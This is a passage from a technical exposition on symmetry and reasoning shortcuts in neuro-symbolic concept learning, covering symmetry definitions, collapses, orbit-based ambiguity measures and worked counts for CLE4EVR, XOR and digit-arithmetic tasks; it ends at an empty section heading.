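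Now give every position its own permutation. There are two permutations of the colours, six of the shapes and two of the materials for each object, so a network with six separate heads has 24 × 24 = 576 possible relabellings. Most of them break the rule. Suppose that $\sigma_1$ relabels the first object's colour and $\sigma_2$ the second's. For any colour *v*, there is a matching scene in which both objects have it. After relabelling, the reported colours are $\sigma_1(v)$ and $\sigma_2(v)$, and these must match too. As this holds for every colour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the same permutation. The same argument applies to shape and material. What remains is one free choice of permutation for each attribute:

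$$2! \times 3! \times 2! = 24$$

The typed definition gives the same 24 symmetries. It requires the two objects to share their permutations from the start, and every relabelling that meets this requirement preserves the label. The labels therefore carry no information about which colour is red, which shape is a cube or which material is metal.

The 12 solutions form a single orbit, so their unexplained share is 0%. Swapping the two colours, the two materials, and cube with star turns a pair of red rubber cubes into a pair of blue metal stars, and a similar choice works for any two matching scenes. The orbit formula gives the same count. Two of the 24 symmetries leave the pair of red rubber cubes unchanged, the identity and the swap of star and toroid, so its orbit contains 24 / 2 = 12 solutions.

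An orbit of concept vectors isn't the same size as an orbit of groundings, however. Swapping star and toroid has no effect on a scene with two cubes, but it changes the network's output for other scenes, so it gives a different grounding. The orbit of the intended grounding contains all 24 relabelled versions. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* counts shortcuts with the orbit formula for a single combination of concepts, which would give 12 here. The chance of success in training depends on the 24 groundings instead, so under the assumptions of the previous section, at most one run in 24, or about 4%, can end in the intended grounding.

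The limit is lower still if the colour and material classifiers use the same features of each object. Both attributes have two values, so the network can output material as colour and colour as material. If it swaps them for both objects, the rule still gives each scene the same label as before. This doubles the number of equally good groundings to 48. Xu's count omits the swap because it isn't a relabelling of values.

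The 0% also applies only to scenes with the label "yes". The other 132 concept vectors fall into seven orbits, one for each combination of attributes that can differ (colour only, shape only, colour and shape, and so on), because the 24 symmetries can change which two colours differ but can't turn a difference in colour into a difference in shape. Three of the orbits contain 12 vectors and four contain 24. The symmetries relate only 1,302 of the 8,646 pairs of these vectors, which leaves an unexplained share of about 85%. The same symmetry group can thus act transitively on the concept vectors for one label and far from transitively on those for another.

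### Free attributes

Adding the two size positions multiplies the number of matching solutions by nine, to 108, and the definitions now give different results for the first time. With separate permutations for the two sizes, the group has 24 × 6 × 6 = 864 members and is still transitive. With one shared permutation for size, the group has 24 × 6 = 144 members and preserves whether the two objects have equal sizes. The solutions then split into 36 with equal sizes and 72 with unequal sizes, and no symmetry maps a solution of one kind to a solution of the other. This leaves 36 × 72 = 2,592 of the 5,778 pairs of solutions (44.86%) unrelated by any symmetry.

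The rule never mentions sizes, so neither figure means that it treats them differently. A position that no rule restricts contributes all of its permutations to the symmetry group, and Xu warns that these reflect a missing constraint, not a real regularity of the rule. A network can also report the same size for every object without affecting any label, and that mapping is not a permutation. Xu therefore treats the six positions that the rule mentions as the primary case.

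### The padding dispute

The definition that uses one permutation for all positions doesn't directly apply to CLE4EVR, because the task's two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes don't share a common set of values to permute. The task also violates the condition against repeated values, since its rule requires repetition. Xu points out that none of the four visual and driving tasks in Takemura and colleagues' evaluation satisfies the stated conditions. In Kandinsky, shapes and colours both have three values, but they are different sets of values. The driving tasks have twenty independent yes/no detectors, so some values must repeat.

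To see what happens if somebody applies the definition anyway, Xu pads the value sets. Each set receives numbers in the order in which the configuration file lists its values, and the shorter sets get dummy values until all have the same size. For CLE4EVR, this gives:

| Number | Colour | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red or blue | Cube | Rubber or metal |
| 1 | The other colour | Star | The other material |
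| 2 | Dummy | Toroid | Dummy |

Xu then looks for permutations of 0, 1 and 2 that preserve the matching scenes when applied at all six positions. A permutation that moved 2 would turn a real colour into the dummy, so only the identity and the swap of 0 and 1 qualify. The swap changes the colours and materials in every solution, so it sorts the 12 solutions into six pairs. Only these six of the 66 possible pairs are related by a symmetry, which leaves 60 (90.91%) unexplained.

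Here is how the three definitions compare on the same rule:

| Definition | Symmetries (6 positions) | Unexplained share | Symmetries (8 positions) | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation per position | 24 | 0% | 864 | 0% |
| One permutation per type | 24 | 0% | 144 | 44.86% |
| Padded single permutation | 2 | 90.91% | 2 | 99.07% |

The padded result links swaps that have nothing to do with one another. It allows an exchange of cube and star only together with an exchange of both colours and both materials, and it doesn't allow the toroid to change at all. The rule contains no such links. They come from the numbers, and when Xu changed the order of the shapes in the list, the protected shape changed too:

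| Order of shapes | Shape that cannot change |
|---|---|
| Cube, star, toroid | Toroid |
| Star, cube, toroid | Toroid |
| Toroid, star, cube | Cube |
| Toroid, cube, star | Star |

It is always the last shape, because only that shape shares its number with the dummy values. The 90.91% figure is the same in every order, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

Per-position symmetry doesn't have this problem. Let $\eta$ rename the values at each position. If $\sigma$ is a symmetry of the original rule, then $\eta\sigma\eta^{-1}$, which undoes the renaming, applies $\sigma$ and renames again, is a symmetry of the renamed rule. This pairs the symmetries of the two rules one to one, so the sizes of the group and its orbits don't depend on the names. The typed definition has the same property as long as $\eta$ renames values the same way at all positions of the same type.

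Xu also tested 5,433 randomly generated rule sets whose positions have different numbers of possible values. Under the padded definition, 97.00% of them have no symmetry besides the identity, compared with 61.72% under the per-position definition. On CLE4EVR, the padded definition would leave most of the label-preserving errors made by Xu's trained models unexplained, although a symmetry relates every one of these errors to the truth.

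These results show that padding is a bad way to apply the single-permutation definition, but not that Takemura and colleagues made this mistake. The 90.91% is Xu's own calculation, and it doesn't strictly follow the original definition, which considers only solutions without repeated values. CLE4EVR has no such solutions after padding, so every permutation would trivially preserve the empty set. Xu had to drop the condition to get an informative result.

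An equally direct encoding works by labelling each value with its type, as in "colour: red" and "shape: cube". All the values can then go into one large set without any two sharing a number. The permutations of this set that preserve the solutions are the typed symmetries, and the unexplained share on the six positions is 0%. Whether the definition gives a sensible or a misleading answer therefore depends on the encoding, which the definition doesn't specify.

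Takemura and colleagues report 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts for CLE4EVR, with eight network outputs. Their appendix describes the encoding only in words, as keeping all eight concepts and using four synthetic samples to represent the rule. Xu concedes that this isn't enough to reconstruct the encoding and doesn't claim that the count is wrong under it. The eight labels may be the names of attribute positions, such as "colour of object 1". A one-to-one grounding would then assign each network output to a position, and no padding would be needed. This reading fits the equal numbers of outputs and labels, but their paper doesn't confirm it. If it is correct, their count concerns exchanges of positions and has no direct bearing on Xu's value symmetries.

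The number of shapes and colours in CLE4EVR is also uncertain. Bortolotti and colleagues list ten shapes and ten colours in one table of their paper and nine shapes and eight colours in its appendix, while the default configuration, which Xu uses, has three shapes and two colours. With nine shapes, eight colours and two materials, the group would have 9! × 8! × 2! members, about 29 billion, but the matching scenes would still form a single orbit because the argument for transitivity doesn't depend on how many values an attribute has.

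### Constraint symmetry and solution symmetry

Similar disagreements arose earlier in constraint programming, where a solver searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. *Symmetry in Constraint Programming* (Gent, Petrie and Puget, 2006) illustrates symmetry with a chess puzzle in which nine queens and one king of each colour must be placed so that no piece is on a line with an opposing queen. Rotating or reflecting the board gives eight versions of a solution, and swapping black and white doubles this to 16. If the squares are positions and the pieces are values, swapping the colours applies the same permutation of values across the whole board, while a rotation permutes the positions.

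Gent and colleagues observe that many papers on symmetry never define it, and that those that do often give fundamentally different definitions. In *Symmetry Definitions for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2005) sort these definitions into two kinds. Solution symmetries preserve the set of solutions, while constraint symmetries preserve the constraints. Every constraint symmetry is also a solution symmetry, but not every solution symmetry is a constraint symmetry.

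Suppose a rule is satisfied when three digits are all equal, and it is written as two constraints: the first digit equals the second, and the second equals the third. Swapping the first and second digits preserves the set of solutions, but it turns the second constraint into "the first equals the third", which isn't one of the two. The swap is therefore a solution symmetry but not a constraint symmetry. Adding "the first equals the third" as a redundant constraint would make it both, without changing the solutions.

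Solution symmetry is the relevant kind for a neuro-symbolic predictor because the label probability is a sum over the solution set. Two ways of writing a rule that have the same solution sets therefore give exactly the same loss. For this reason, the definitions by Takemura and colleagues and by Xu include only solution symmetries. Someone who looks only for patterns in the text of the rules can overlook relabellings that give the same training loss as the intended grounding.

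Solution symmetry without any further restriction is too broad, though. In constraint programming, a symmetry can rearrange pairs of a position and a value, for instance sending "position 1 has value 0" to "position 2 has value 1". Xu cites an example from Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint Symmetry and Solution Symmetry*, in which a problem with *n* positions and *d* values has only one solution. The solution uses *n* of the *nd* pairs. Any rearrangement of these *n* pairs among themselves preserves it, as does any rearrangement of the *n*(*d* − 1) unused pairs, so the number of solution symmetries is

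$$n! \times (n(d-1))!$$

A problem with three positions, three values each and a single solution therefore has 6 × 720 = 4,320 symmetries. Most of them don't correspond to any relabelling of a network's concepts. If the solution is (0, 0, 0), for example, one symmetry exchanges "position 1 has value 1" with "position 2 has value 1". Applied to the concept vector (1, 0, 0), it gives position 2 two values and position 1 none. Value permutations and exchanges of positions always turn a concept vector into another concept vector, which is why the definitions for neuro-symbolic rules build on them.

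Even among value relabellings, a single solution doesn't guarantee that the meanings are fixed. If the label is "yes" only for (0, 0, 0), 1 and 2 can be swapped independently at each position without affecting any label, which gives eight per-position symmetries. All eight leave the solution unchanged, so there is nothing left for a solver to determine, but a network could still classify every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1.

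The two fields also use symmetry for different purposes. Symmetric solutions to a scheduling problem are equally good, so a solver can save time by finding one and skipping the rest. Takemura and colleagues stress, however, that a neuro-symbolic system needs one particular solution, the intended grounding.

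## Ambiguity that no symmetry explains

A rule set can have no symmetry besides the identity and still let a network get every training label right with the wrong concepts. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the symmetry group is trivial, meaning that it contains only the identity, then no symmetry turns one valid grounding into a different one, because the identity leaves every grounding unchanged. This does not imply that there is only one valid grounding.

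### A trivial group with two valid groundings

A small change to the successor problem shows the gap. Three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that the second value is exactly one more than the first, this time without counting modulo 3. Two one-to-one groundings satisfy it:

- 0, 1, 2 (the intended one)
- 1, 2, 0

The permutation that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 turns the first grounding into the second. But it turns the second into 2, 0, 1, which breaks the rule, so it isn't a symmetry and the group is trivial. The rule also passes the test of single swaps, because the two groundings differ by a cycle of three values, but it still has one shortcut.

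For any two one-to-one groundings of the same images, exactly one permutation of values maps the first to the second. A trivial group only means that each of these permutations fails on some other valid grounding. Takemura and colleagues make this point, and they call finding a complete set of sufficient conditions for uniqueness the most pressing problem their work leaves open.

This example violates our assumption of complete data because its rule covers only one pair of images. With complete data, any shortcut that permutes values is a symmetry, so a trivial group excludes all such shortcuts. We still have to check groundings that merge values and groundings that treat each whole scene as a separate case.

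### Collapses

A collapse is a grounding that gives the same name to different things. Suppose that one shared classifier reads the colours of two objects, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is blue. Six groundings get every label right:

| Red, yellow and blue reported as | Type |
|---|---|
| Red, yellow, blue | Intended grounding |
| Yellow, red, blue | Symmetry |
| Red, red, blue | Collapse |
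| Yellow, yellow, blue | Collapse |
| Blue, blue, red | Collapse |
| Blue, blue, yellow | Collapse |

The last two rows exchange "blue" and "not blue". No permutation of the colours can do this, because it would have to turn two colours into blue. If such a network receives two blue objects and reports two red ones, its label is correct, but no symmetry of the rule maps the true colours to the reported ones.

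In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give a similar example with digits. The label indicates whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the network outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Every label it predicts is correct, though it never outputs 2 to 9.

Bortolotti and colleagues mainly study networks that learn the rules together with the concepts. For these networks, they accept concepts that match the true ones up to reordering and an invertible relabelling of each concept, since the learned rules can undo both and a person can work out afterwards which name belongs to which concept. Renaming cannot undo a collapse of several true values into one, because the reported value no longer determines the true one. When the rules are fixed in advance, they do not accept reordering or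 relabelling either, and they count every deterministic map that preserves the labels, invertible or not, minus one for the intended grounding.

Takemura and colleagues restrict groundings to be one-to-one, which excludes collapses, but they count shortcuts both with and without this restriction. Without it, they find 35 shortcuts for MNAdd-EvenOdd, 34 of which merge digits. All four shortcuts for MNMath and both for MNAdd-Half also merge digits. So even when a task has no shortcuts under the restriction, a network that is free to give several digits the same name may still have some.

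### When a trivial group is enough

Collapses need a symmetry after all if the data are complete and the network judges each position on its own. Suppose that such a network gets every label right but reports the same value for red and yellow at some position. Take any scene with red at this position and change the red to yellow. The network's report stays the same, and so does its label. Since the network is right about both scenes, they must have the same correct label. Swapping red and yellow at this position therefore preserves every label, which makes it a symmetry. (If one classifier reads several positions, the same argument applies to each of them in turn, so swapping the two values everywhere is a symmetry too.)

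A trivial group then excludes collapses as well as permutations, leaving only the intended grounding. This covers networks that always report a definite value. A theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues extends such results to networks that are uncertain. If no deterministic shortcut exists, no probabilistic one does either, as long as the system can't raise the probability it gives a label by spreading probability over concept vectors with different labels. DeepProbLog and other systems that sum probabilities in the same way meet this condition.

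MNAdd-Half escapes the argument because its training data contain only a few sums.

For a single shared classifier, Marconato and colleagues take another sufficient condition from a 2023 paper by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. When every position in a scene has the same value, changing them all to any other single value must change the label. If the classifier reads 3 as 5, it gives a scene full of 3s the label of a scene full of 5s, which is wrong by assumption. The condition excludes both permutations and collapses, and checking it doesn't require computing a symmetry group.

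However, the condition can't hold if there are more values than labels, so it fails for every yes/no label with three or more values. It also isn't necessary when the data is complete. Suppose the label is "yes" when the first digit is larger than the second. Every pair of equal digits gives "no", so the condition fails, but the labels still determine the grounding because only the intended one preserves the order of all ten digits.

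### The rule "a or b"

Now suppose the network sees the whole scene at once. There are two yes/no concepts, *a* and *b*, and the label is "yes" if at least one is present. Marconato and colleagues compare this rule with the label 2*a* + *b*, which is different for each of the four concept vectors and so allows no shortcut. Under "a or b", the concept vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all have the label "yes".

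No negation preserves this set. Negating *a*, *b* or both swaps the four concept vectors in two pairs, so any set it preserves must consist of whole pairs and have an even number of members, but this set has three. Xu uses this parity argument in a proof about the difficulty of finding symmetries. The argument also applies to longer rules of the same form, since an "or" of *n* concepts has $2^n - 1$ solutions, which is always odd.

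If the data are complete and each concept has its own detector that responds only to that concept, the trivial symmetry group fixes the meanings. This also follows directly from how the detectors behave. Neither can fire when both concepts are absent. If only *a* is present, the detector for *b* does not fire, so the detector for *a* must, and the same holds with *a* and *b* swapped.

An encoder that sees the whole scene has more freedom. As in the driving task, it can map each of the three "yes" vectors to any of the three, but it must map (0, 0) to itself. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 label-preserving maps.

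| What the map does to the three "yes" vectors | Number of maps |
|---|---|
| Keeps all three distinct | 6 |
| Merges two of them | 18 |
| Merges all three | 3 |

Only the six maps in the first row are invertible. One is the identity, and another exchanges *a* and *b*, which is a symmetry if the definition allows positions to be exchanged. Confusing pedestrians with red lights is an example of this exchange. The other four maps mix the two concepts. In one, the first output is true when exactly one of *a* and *b* is present, and the second output equals *b*. These two outputs determine *a* and *b*, but the first is not a relabelling of either.

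So permutations of values account for only the identity, and exchanges of positions add one more map. Even if we counted every invertible map as a symmetry, 21 of the 27 maps would remain unexplained. The unexplained share grows quickly with the number of solutions. In the driving task, only 6! × 2! = 1,440 of the 186,624 groundings are invertible, less than 1%.

A comparison with two-bit XOR shows how much depends on the encoder:

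| | "a or b" | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving groundings for a whole-scene encoder | 27 | 16 |
| Invertible ones among them | 6 | 4 |
| Groundings if each detector sees only its own bit | 1 | 2 |

With an encoder that sees the whole scene, "a or b" is more ambiguous than XOR. Restricting each detector to its own bit removes all 26 shortcuts for "a or b" but leaves one for XOR, which negates both bits. This symmetry remains because each detector can negate its own bit without seeing the other.

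Symmetries and collapses also differ in which concept vectors a trained network outputs. Marconato and colleagues describe a collapse score, which is one minus the fraction of possible concept vectors that the network outputs. A network that outputs (1, 1) for every "yes" scene uses only two of the four vectors and scores 0.5. If a network instead exchanges *a* and *b*, it uses all four and scores 0, the same as a network that learned the intended concepts. A low score therefore can't show that the concepts have their intended meaning, and computing it requires concept annotations.

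### The unexplained share and orbit coverage

Xu measures how much of the ambiguity symmetries account for by looking at pairs of solutions. Let a solution set have *N* members, with *N* at least 2, and let the symmetry group divide it into orbits $O_1, O_2, \dots$ The unexplained share is the fraction of pairs whose two members lie in different orbits:

$$\rho = 1 - \sum_j \frac{|O_j|\,(|O_j| - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

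This measure is 0 if all solutions form one orbit and 1 if every solution is alone in its orbit. Counting the solutions that have at least one unrelated partner would be less informative, because the count would include no solutions if there is one orbit and all of them if there are two or more.

Orbit coverage takes the point of view of one intended solution *c*. It is the fraction of the alternatives that symmetries generate from *c*:

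$$\kappa(c) = \frac{|\text{orbit of } c| - 1}{N - 1}$$

For the "yes" label of "a or b", value permutations relate none of the three pairs of solutions, so the unexplained share is 100% and the coverage of every solution is 0. If exchanges of positions also count as symmetries, (0, 1) and (1, 0) form one orbit and (1, 1) forms its own. Symmetries then relate one of the three pairs of solutions, so the unexplained share falls to 2/3. Coverage now depends on the scene's contents. It is 1/2 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), since an exchange generates one of the two alternatives to each, and 0 for (1, 1).

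The average coverage of the three solutions is 1/3, which equals 1 − ρ. This equality holds in general because a solution chosen at random lies in the orbit $O_j$ with probability $|O_j|/N$ and has coverage $(|O_j| - 1)/(N - 1)$. Multiplying the two and adding over all orbits gives the sum in the formula for ρ. The average weights all solutions equally, but real scenes are not equally common. If *a* and *b* rarely occur together, the coverage for a typical "yes" scene is close to 1/2.

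When every position is yes/no and the symmetries are negations, there is a shorter formula. A negation never leaves a concept vector unchanged, so each orbit has as many members as the group. With *g* symmetries, Xu obtains

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{g - 1}{N - 1}$$

The share is zero only if *N* equals *g*. Since *g* is always a power of two, a solution set whose size is not a power of two can't form a single orbit under negations.

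### Two inequalities

Even a rule that only joins requirements with "and" can leave ambiguity that no symmetry explains. Xu shows this with a counterexample that came up in a random search of 4,000 rule sets. It refutes the conjecture that such ambiguity arises only from rules like "a or b", which offer alternative ways of reaching the same label. The matching rule of CLE4EVR seems to support that conjecture, since it uses only "and" and symmetry explains its ambiguity.

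Three positions *a*, *b* and *c* each take the value 0, 1 or 2, and the rule requires *b* and *c* to differ from *a*. There are three choices for *a*, and then two each for *b* and *c*, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 solutions. The rule relates *b* and *c* only to *a*, not to each other.

If the permutations $\sigma_a$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_c$, one for each position, together form a symmetry, then $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the same. For any value *v*, the solutions include *a* = *v* together with *b* = *w* for every *w* other than *v*. The relabelled values must also differ, so $\sigma_a(v) \neq \sigma_b(w)$ for all these *w*. But $\sigma_b$ is a permutation, so it maps some value to $\sigma_a(v)$, and that value can only be *v*. Therefore $\sigma_b(v) = \sigma_a(v)$ for every *v*.

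Xu calls this the Forcing Lemma. It applies whenever the pairs of values that appear at two positions across the solutions are exactly the unequal pairs or exactly the equal pairs. The second case explains why the two objects in CLE4EVR must share the same colour permutation.

Applying the lemma to *a* and *c* as well shows that all three positions share one permutation. A shared permutation preserves whether *b* and *c* are equal, so no symmetry can turn a solution with *b* = *c* into one with *b* ≠ *c*. Of the 12 solutions, six have *b* = *c*, such as (0, 1, 1), and six have *b* ≠ *c*, such as (0, 1, 2). All six shared permutations preserve the rule, and they connect the solutions within each kind, so there are two orbits of six.

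Symmetries relate 15 pairs in each orbit, or 30 of the 66 pairs in total. The unexplained share is therefore 36/66, about 55%, and every solution has a coverage of 5/11. Allowing exchanges of positions doesn't explain any more pairs, because the only exchange that preserves the rule swaps *b* and *c*, which can't make equal values unequal.

In this example, the average and individual coverages agree because the orbits have the same size. With ten values instead of three, the rule has 810 solutions, 90 with *b* = *c* and 720 with *b* ≠ *c*. The unexplained share drops to about 20% on average, but symmetry accounts for most of the ambiguity only in the larger orbit. Symmetries generate 89% of the alternatives for a scene in which *b* and *c* differ, but only 11% for a scene in which they are equal.

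### What a share of zero means

An unexplained share of zero means that symmetries account for all the alternatives to the intended solution, but alternatives may still exist. The 12 matching scenes of CLE4EVR have an unexplained share of 0%, yet 24 groundings fit the labels equally well. Xu makes the same distinction, describing such a rule as identifiable up to symmetry rather than as having a unique solution.

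A share of zero does not exclude collapses either. Under XOR, a network that takes the whole scene as input can output (0, 1) for both "yes" vectors. Its only error on these scenes is on (1, 0), which becomes (0, 1) when both bits are negated. This symmetry explains the error on that scene, although the network's grounding as a whole is not invertible.

A high share doesn't mean a rule is badly ambiguous either. The "yes" label of "a or b" has a share of 100% under negations, but a single shared detector trained on all four combinations has only one way to get every label right. Both labels of XOR have a share of zero, yet the same training can't determine which images are ones.

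## Arithmetic rules: sums, products and parity

In a standard neuro-symbolic task, a network sees two handwritten digits and learns from their sum alone. If training covers all 100 pairs of digits, the sums determine the meaning of every digit. If the label is only whether the sum is odd or even, more than 19 million groundings fit the same images equally well.

### The sum

Suppose that separate classifiers read the two images, so each position can have its own permutation of the digits. A symmetry then has to satisfy $\sigma_1(a) + \sigma_2(b) = a + b$ for all digits *a* and *b*, which we can rearrange to

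$$\sigma_1(a) - a = b - \sigma_2(b)$$

The left side doesn't depend on *b* and the right side doesn't depend on *a*, so both equal a constant *k*. One classifier therefore reports every digit *k* too high and the other *k* too low. Each classifier's outputs must be a permutation of the digits 0 to 9, so *k* must be 0, because shifting up would push 9 out of the range and shifting down would push 0 out. Xu uses this argument to prove that the sum has no system-wide value symmetry besides the identity. The proof depends on the range being limited, since every *k* would give a symmetry if the classifiers could output any whole number.

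The classifiers also cannot merge digits. Since no digit is negative, the example 0 + 0 = 0 forces both classifiers to read 0 as 0. The examples *a* + 0 = *a* and 0 + *a* = *a* then determine how they read every other digit. Together, these examples cover only 19 of the 100 digit pairs.

When both images go through the same classifier, ten pairs, one of each digit with itself, are enough to fix the meaning of every digit. If the classifier maps the digit *a* to $\alpha(a)$, two images of *a* give the equation $2\alpha(a) = 2a$, so $\alpha(a) = a$. For example, two images of a 3 have the label 6, and a network that assigns both the same value can only get 6 if that value is 3.

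Bortolotti and colleagues likewise state that addition has no shortcuts when the network processes the digits separately. This condition is essential. Exchanging the two positions always preserves a sum, so a network that sees both images at once can report (7, 2) for a 2 and a 7. It can also treat each pair of digits as a separate case. The solution sets of the sums 0 to 18 have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 members, and then shrink back to 1. Counting as we did for the driving task gives

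$$(1^1 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 3^3 \cdots 9^9)^2 \times 10^{10} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{78}$$

groundings that get every sum right.

### The product

Products fix the digits too. With separate classifiers, 1 × 1 = 1 forces both to read 1 as 1, because no other pair of digits has product 1. The examples *a* × 1 = *a* and 1 × *a* = *a* then determine the remaining digits. With a shared classifier, two images of *a* require $\alpha(a)^2 = a^2$, and *a* is the only digit with that square.

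The range of values matters here too. If the images showed whole numbers from −9 to 9, a shared classifier could reverse every sign without changing any product. Even equal pairs would not reveal the sign, because 3 × 3 and (−3) × (−3) are both 9.

### From wrong labels to wrong digits

These proofs assume that the network gets every label right, but trained networks make some mistakes. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, studied how many digits a shared classifier can misread when only a few of its labels are wrong. Their main condition, from the previous section, is that when every position in an example has the same value, different values must give different labels. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for learning the digits under every possible distribution of the data. It is necessary because the data might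 contain images of only one digit, and every training pair is then an equal pair. Sums and products meet the condition, but XOR fails it because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label.

For two digits, we can derive the bound in a few lines. Let $p_{ab}$ be the fraction of images that show *a* but that the classifier reads as *b*. There are 90 possible confusions of this kind, and their fractions add up to the digit error *R*. If we draw two images independently, the chance that both show *a* and the classifier reads both as *b* is $p_{ab}^2$, and the label is then wrong. The label error *L* is therefore at least the sum of the 90 squares. For a given total *R*, this sum is smallest when all the fractions are equal, so

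$$L \ge \frac{R^2}{90}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad R \le \sqrt{90\,L}$$

This is a weak guarantee. A label error of 1% still allows a digit error of up to 95%.

A much better bound holds for sums. If the classifier misreads exactly one of the two digits, the sum is always wrong, so *L* is at least 2*R*(1 − *R*). With a label error of 1%, the digit error must then be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The weaker bound rules out the higher range, so the digit error is at most about 0.5%. Wang and colleagues prove in general that the digit error is at most proportional to a small label error if the rule meets their main condition and has a position where any single change alters the label.

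The product meets the main condition but has no such position, because when one digit is 0, the other can change without affecting the product. Suppose that 99% of all images show a 0, and that a classifier reads these correctly but misreads every other digit as a different non-zero digit. Its digit error is 1%, but it can get a product wrong only when neither image shows a 0, which happens for 0.01% of pairs. The label error is the square of the digit error, as the weak bound allows. When all ten digits are equally common, the other digit is 0 only one time in ten, and most misread digits produce a wrong product.

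### The parity of the sum

If the label indicates only whether the sum of the two digits is odd, a shared classifier $\alpha$ gets every label right if $\alpha(a) + \alpha(b)$ is odd exactly when *a* + *b* is. The classifier must therefore either preserve the parity of all ten digits or change the parity of all ten. If it preserved the parity of *a* and changed that of *b*, it would get the label for that pair wrong.

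In both cases, each of the ten digits has five possible readings. The number of maps that preserve every label is therefore

$$2 \times 5^{10} = 19{,}531{,}250$$

To count the one-to-one maps among them, suppose first that parity stays the same. The five even digits can then trade places in 5! = 120 ways, and so can the five odd digits. If parity changes, there are 120 ways to send the even digits to the odd ones and 120 ways to send the odd digits to the even ones. The total is

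$$2 \times 5! \times 5! = 28{,}800$$

These 28,800 relabellings are the symmetries of the rule, and they make up only about 0.15% of the maps that preserve the labels. All the other maps send at least two digits to the same digit. With two separate classifiers, the number of label-preserving combinations rises to $2 \times 5^{20}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{14}$.

Under the earlier assumptions about random starting weights, the chance of ending in the intended grounding is at most 1 in 28,800. Even a network that never merged digits would average one correct digit in ten, no better than guessing, because half of the symmetries swap even and odd digits and leave none correct, while the other half preserve parity and leave two of the ten correct on average.

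Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on both rules, using data that included all combinations of digits. For the sum, its accuracy was 0.99 on digits and 0.98 on labels, while for parity it was 0.47 on digits and 0.99 on labels. They matched reported digits to true digits before scoring, so a pure permutation would have scored close to 1, and a network that used only two of the ten digits would have scored at most about 0.2. The score of 0.47 therefore suggests a partial collapse. Two systems that had to learn the parity rule along with the digits scored 0.20 and 0.22, with collapse scores of 0.80, as expected from a network that uses two digits.

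### Sums with missing pairs

The benchmark tasks based on addition leave out most pairs of digits. For a shared classifier, we can work out what the remaining pairs fix by tracking its errors. Let $e(v) = \alpha(v) - v$ be the amount by which it misreads the digit *v*. If *a* and *b* appear together in training, then $\alpha(a) + \alpha(b) = a + b$, so

$$e(b) = -e(a)$$

If the classifier reads *a* as *a* + 2, it must read *b* as *b* − 2, the next digit in the chain, *c*, as *c* + 2, and so on. The size of the shift is therefore the only free number in a group of digits linked by such pairs.

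MNAdd-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and, in the version by Takemura and colleagues, the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first sum requires $e(0) = -e(0)$, so the classifier must read 0 correctly, and the second then requires it to read 1 correctly. The digits 2, 3 and 4 appear only in sums with each other. If the classifier reads 2 as *t*, it must read 3 as 5 − *t* and 4 as 6 − *t*. All three values must lie between 0 and 4, so *t* can be 2, 3 or 4.

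| *t* | Values reported for the images of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Digits that share a value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 1 and 3 |

Both shortcuts reuse a value, so the intended grounding is the only one-to-one grounding. One more example, such as 3 + 4 = 7, would eliminate both, because (5 − *t*) + (6 − *t*) equals 7 only when *t* = 2.

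Takemura and colleagues used a solver that lists every valid grounding to count the shortcuts for four tasks: MNIST-XOR, MNIST-Half, MNIST-EvenOdd and MNIST-Math. The last three correspond to MNAdd-Half, MNAdd-EvenOdd and MNMath in rsbench.

| Task | Values to tell apart | Shortcuts if values may repeat | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
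| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The one-to-one requirement removes every shortcut in two of the four tasks but has no effect on XOR.

The paper doesn't list the sums behind the count for MNIST-EvenOdd, but the following eight reproduce it exactly:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12 and 2 + 8 = 10
- 1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12 and 3 + 7 = 10

The even digits form one chain and the odd digits another. In the even chain, the classifier can read 0, 2 and 4 too high by any *k* from 0 to 5, as long as it reads 6 and 8 too low by the same amount. A larger *k* would make 4 read as more than 9, and a negative *k* would make 0 read as less than 0. The odd chain also allows six shifts, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 groundings, of which one is correct and 35 are shortcuts. The only one-to-one shortcut shifts both chains by 5, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with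 8 and 4 with 9. For example, the sum 4 + 8 = 12 becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

For sums of two digits and a shared classifier, the alternating signs show when links and arithmetic together fix the digits. Takemura and colleagues leave this question open in general. A linked group of digits is fixed if it contains a closed chain of odd length, because the error must then equal its own negative and so be zero. The shortest such chain is an equal pair such as 3 + 3, and the next shortest has three pairs, such as 2 + 3, 3 + 4 and 2 + 4. Without an odd chain, the group is fixed only if the range of digits allows no shift. For example, the sums 0 + 4 = 4 and 9 + 4 = 13 fix their digits because the classifier would have to shift 0 and 9 in the same direction, which would take one of them out of range.

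### All solutions of one sum

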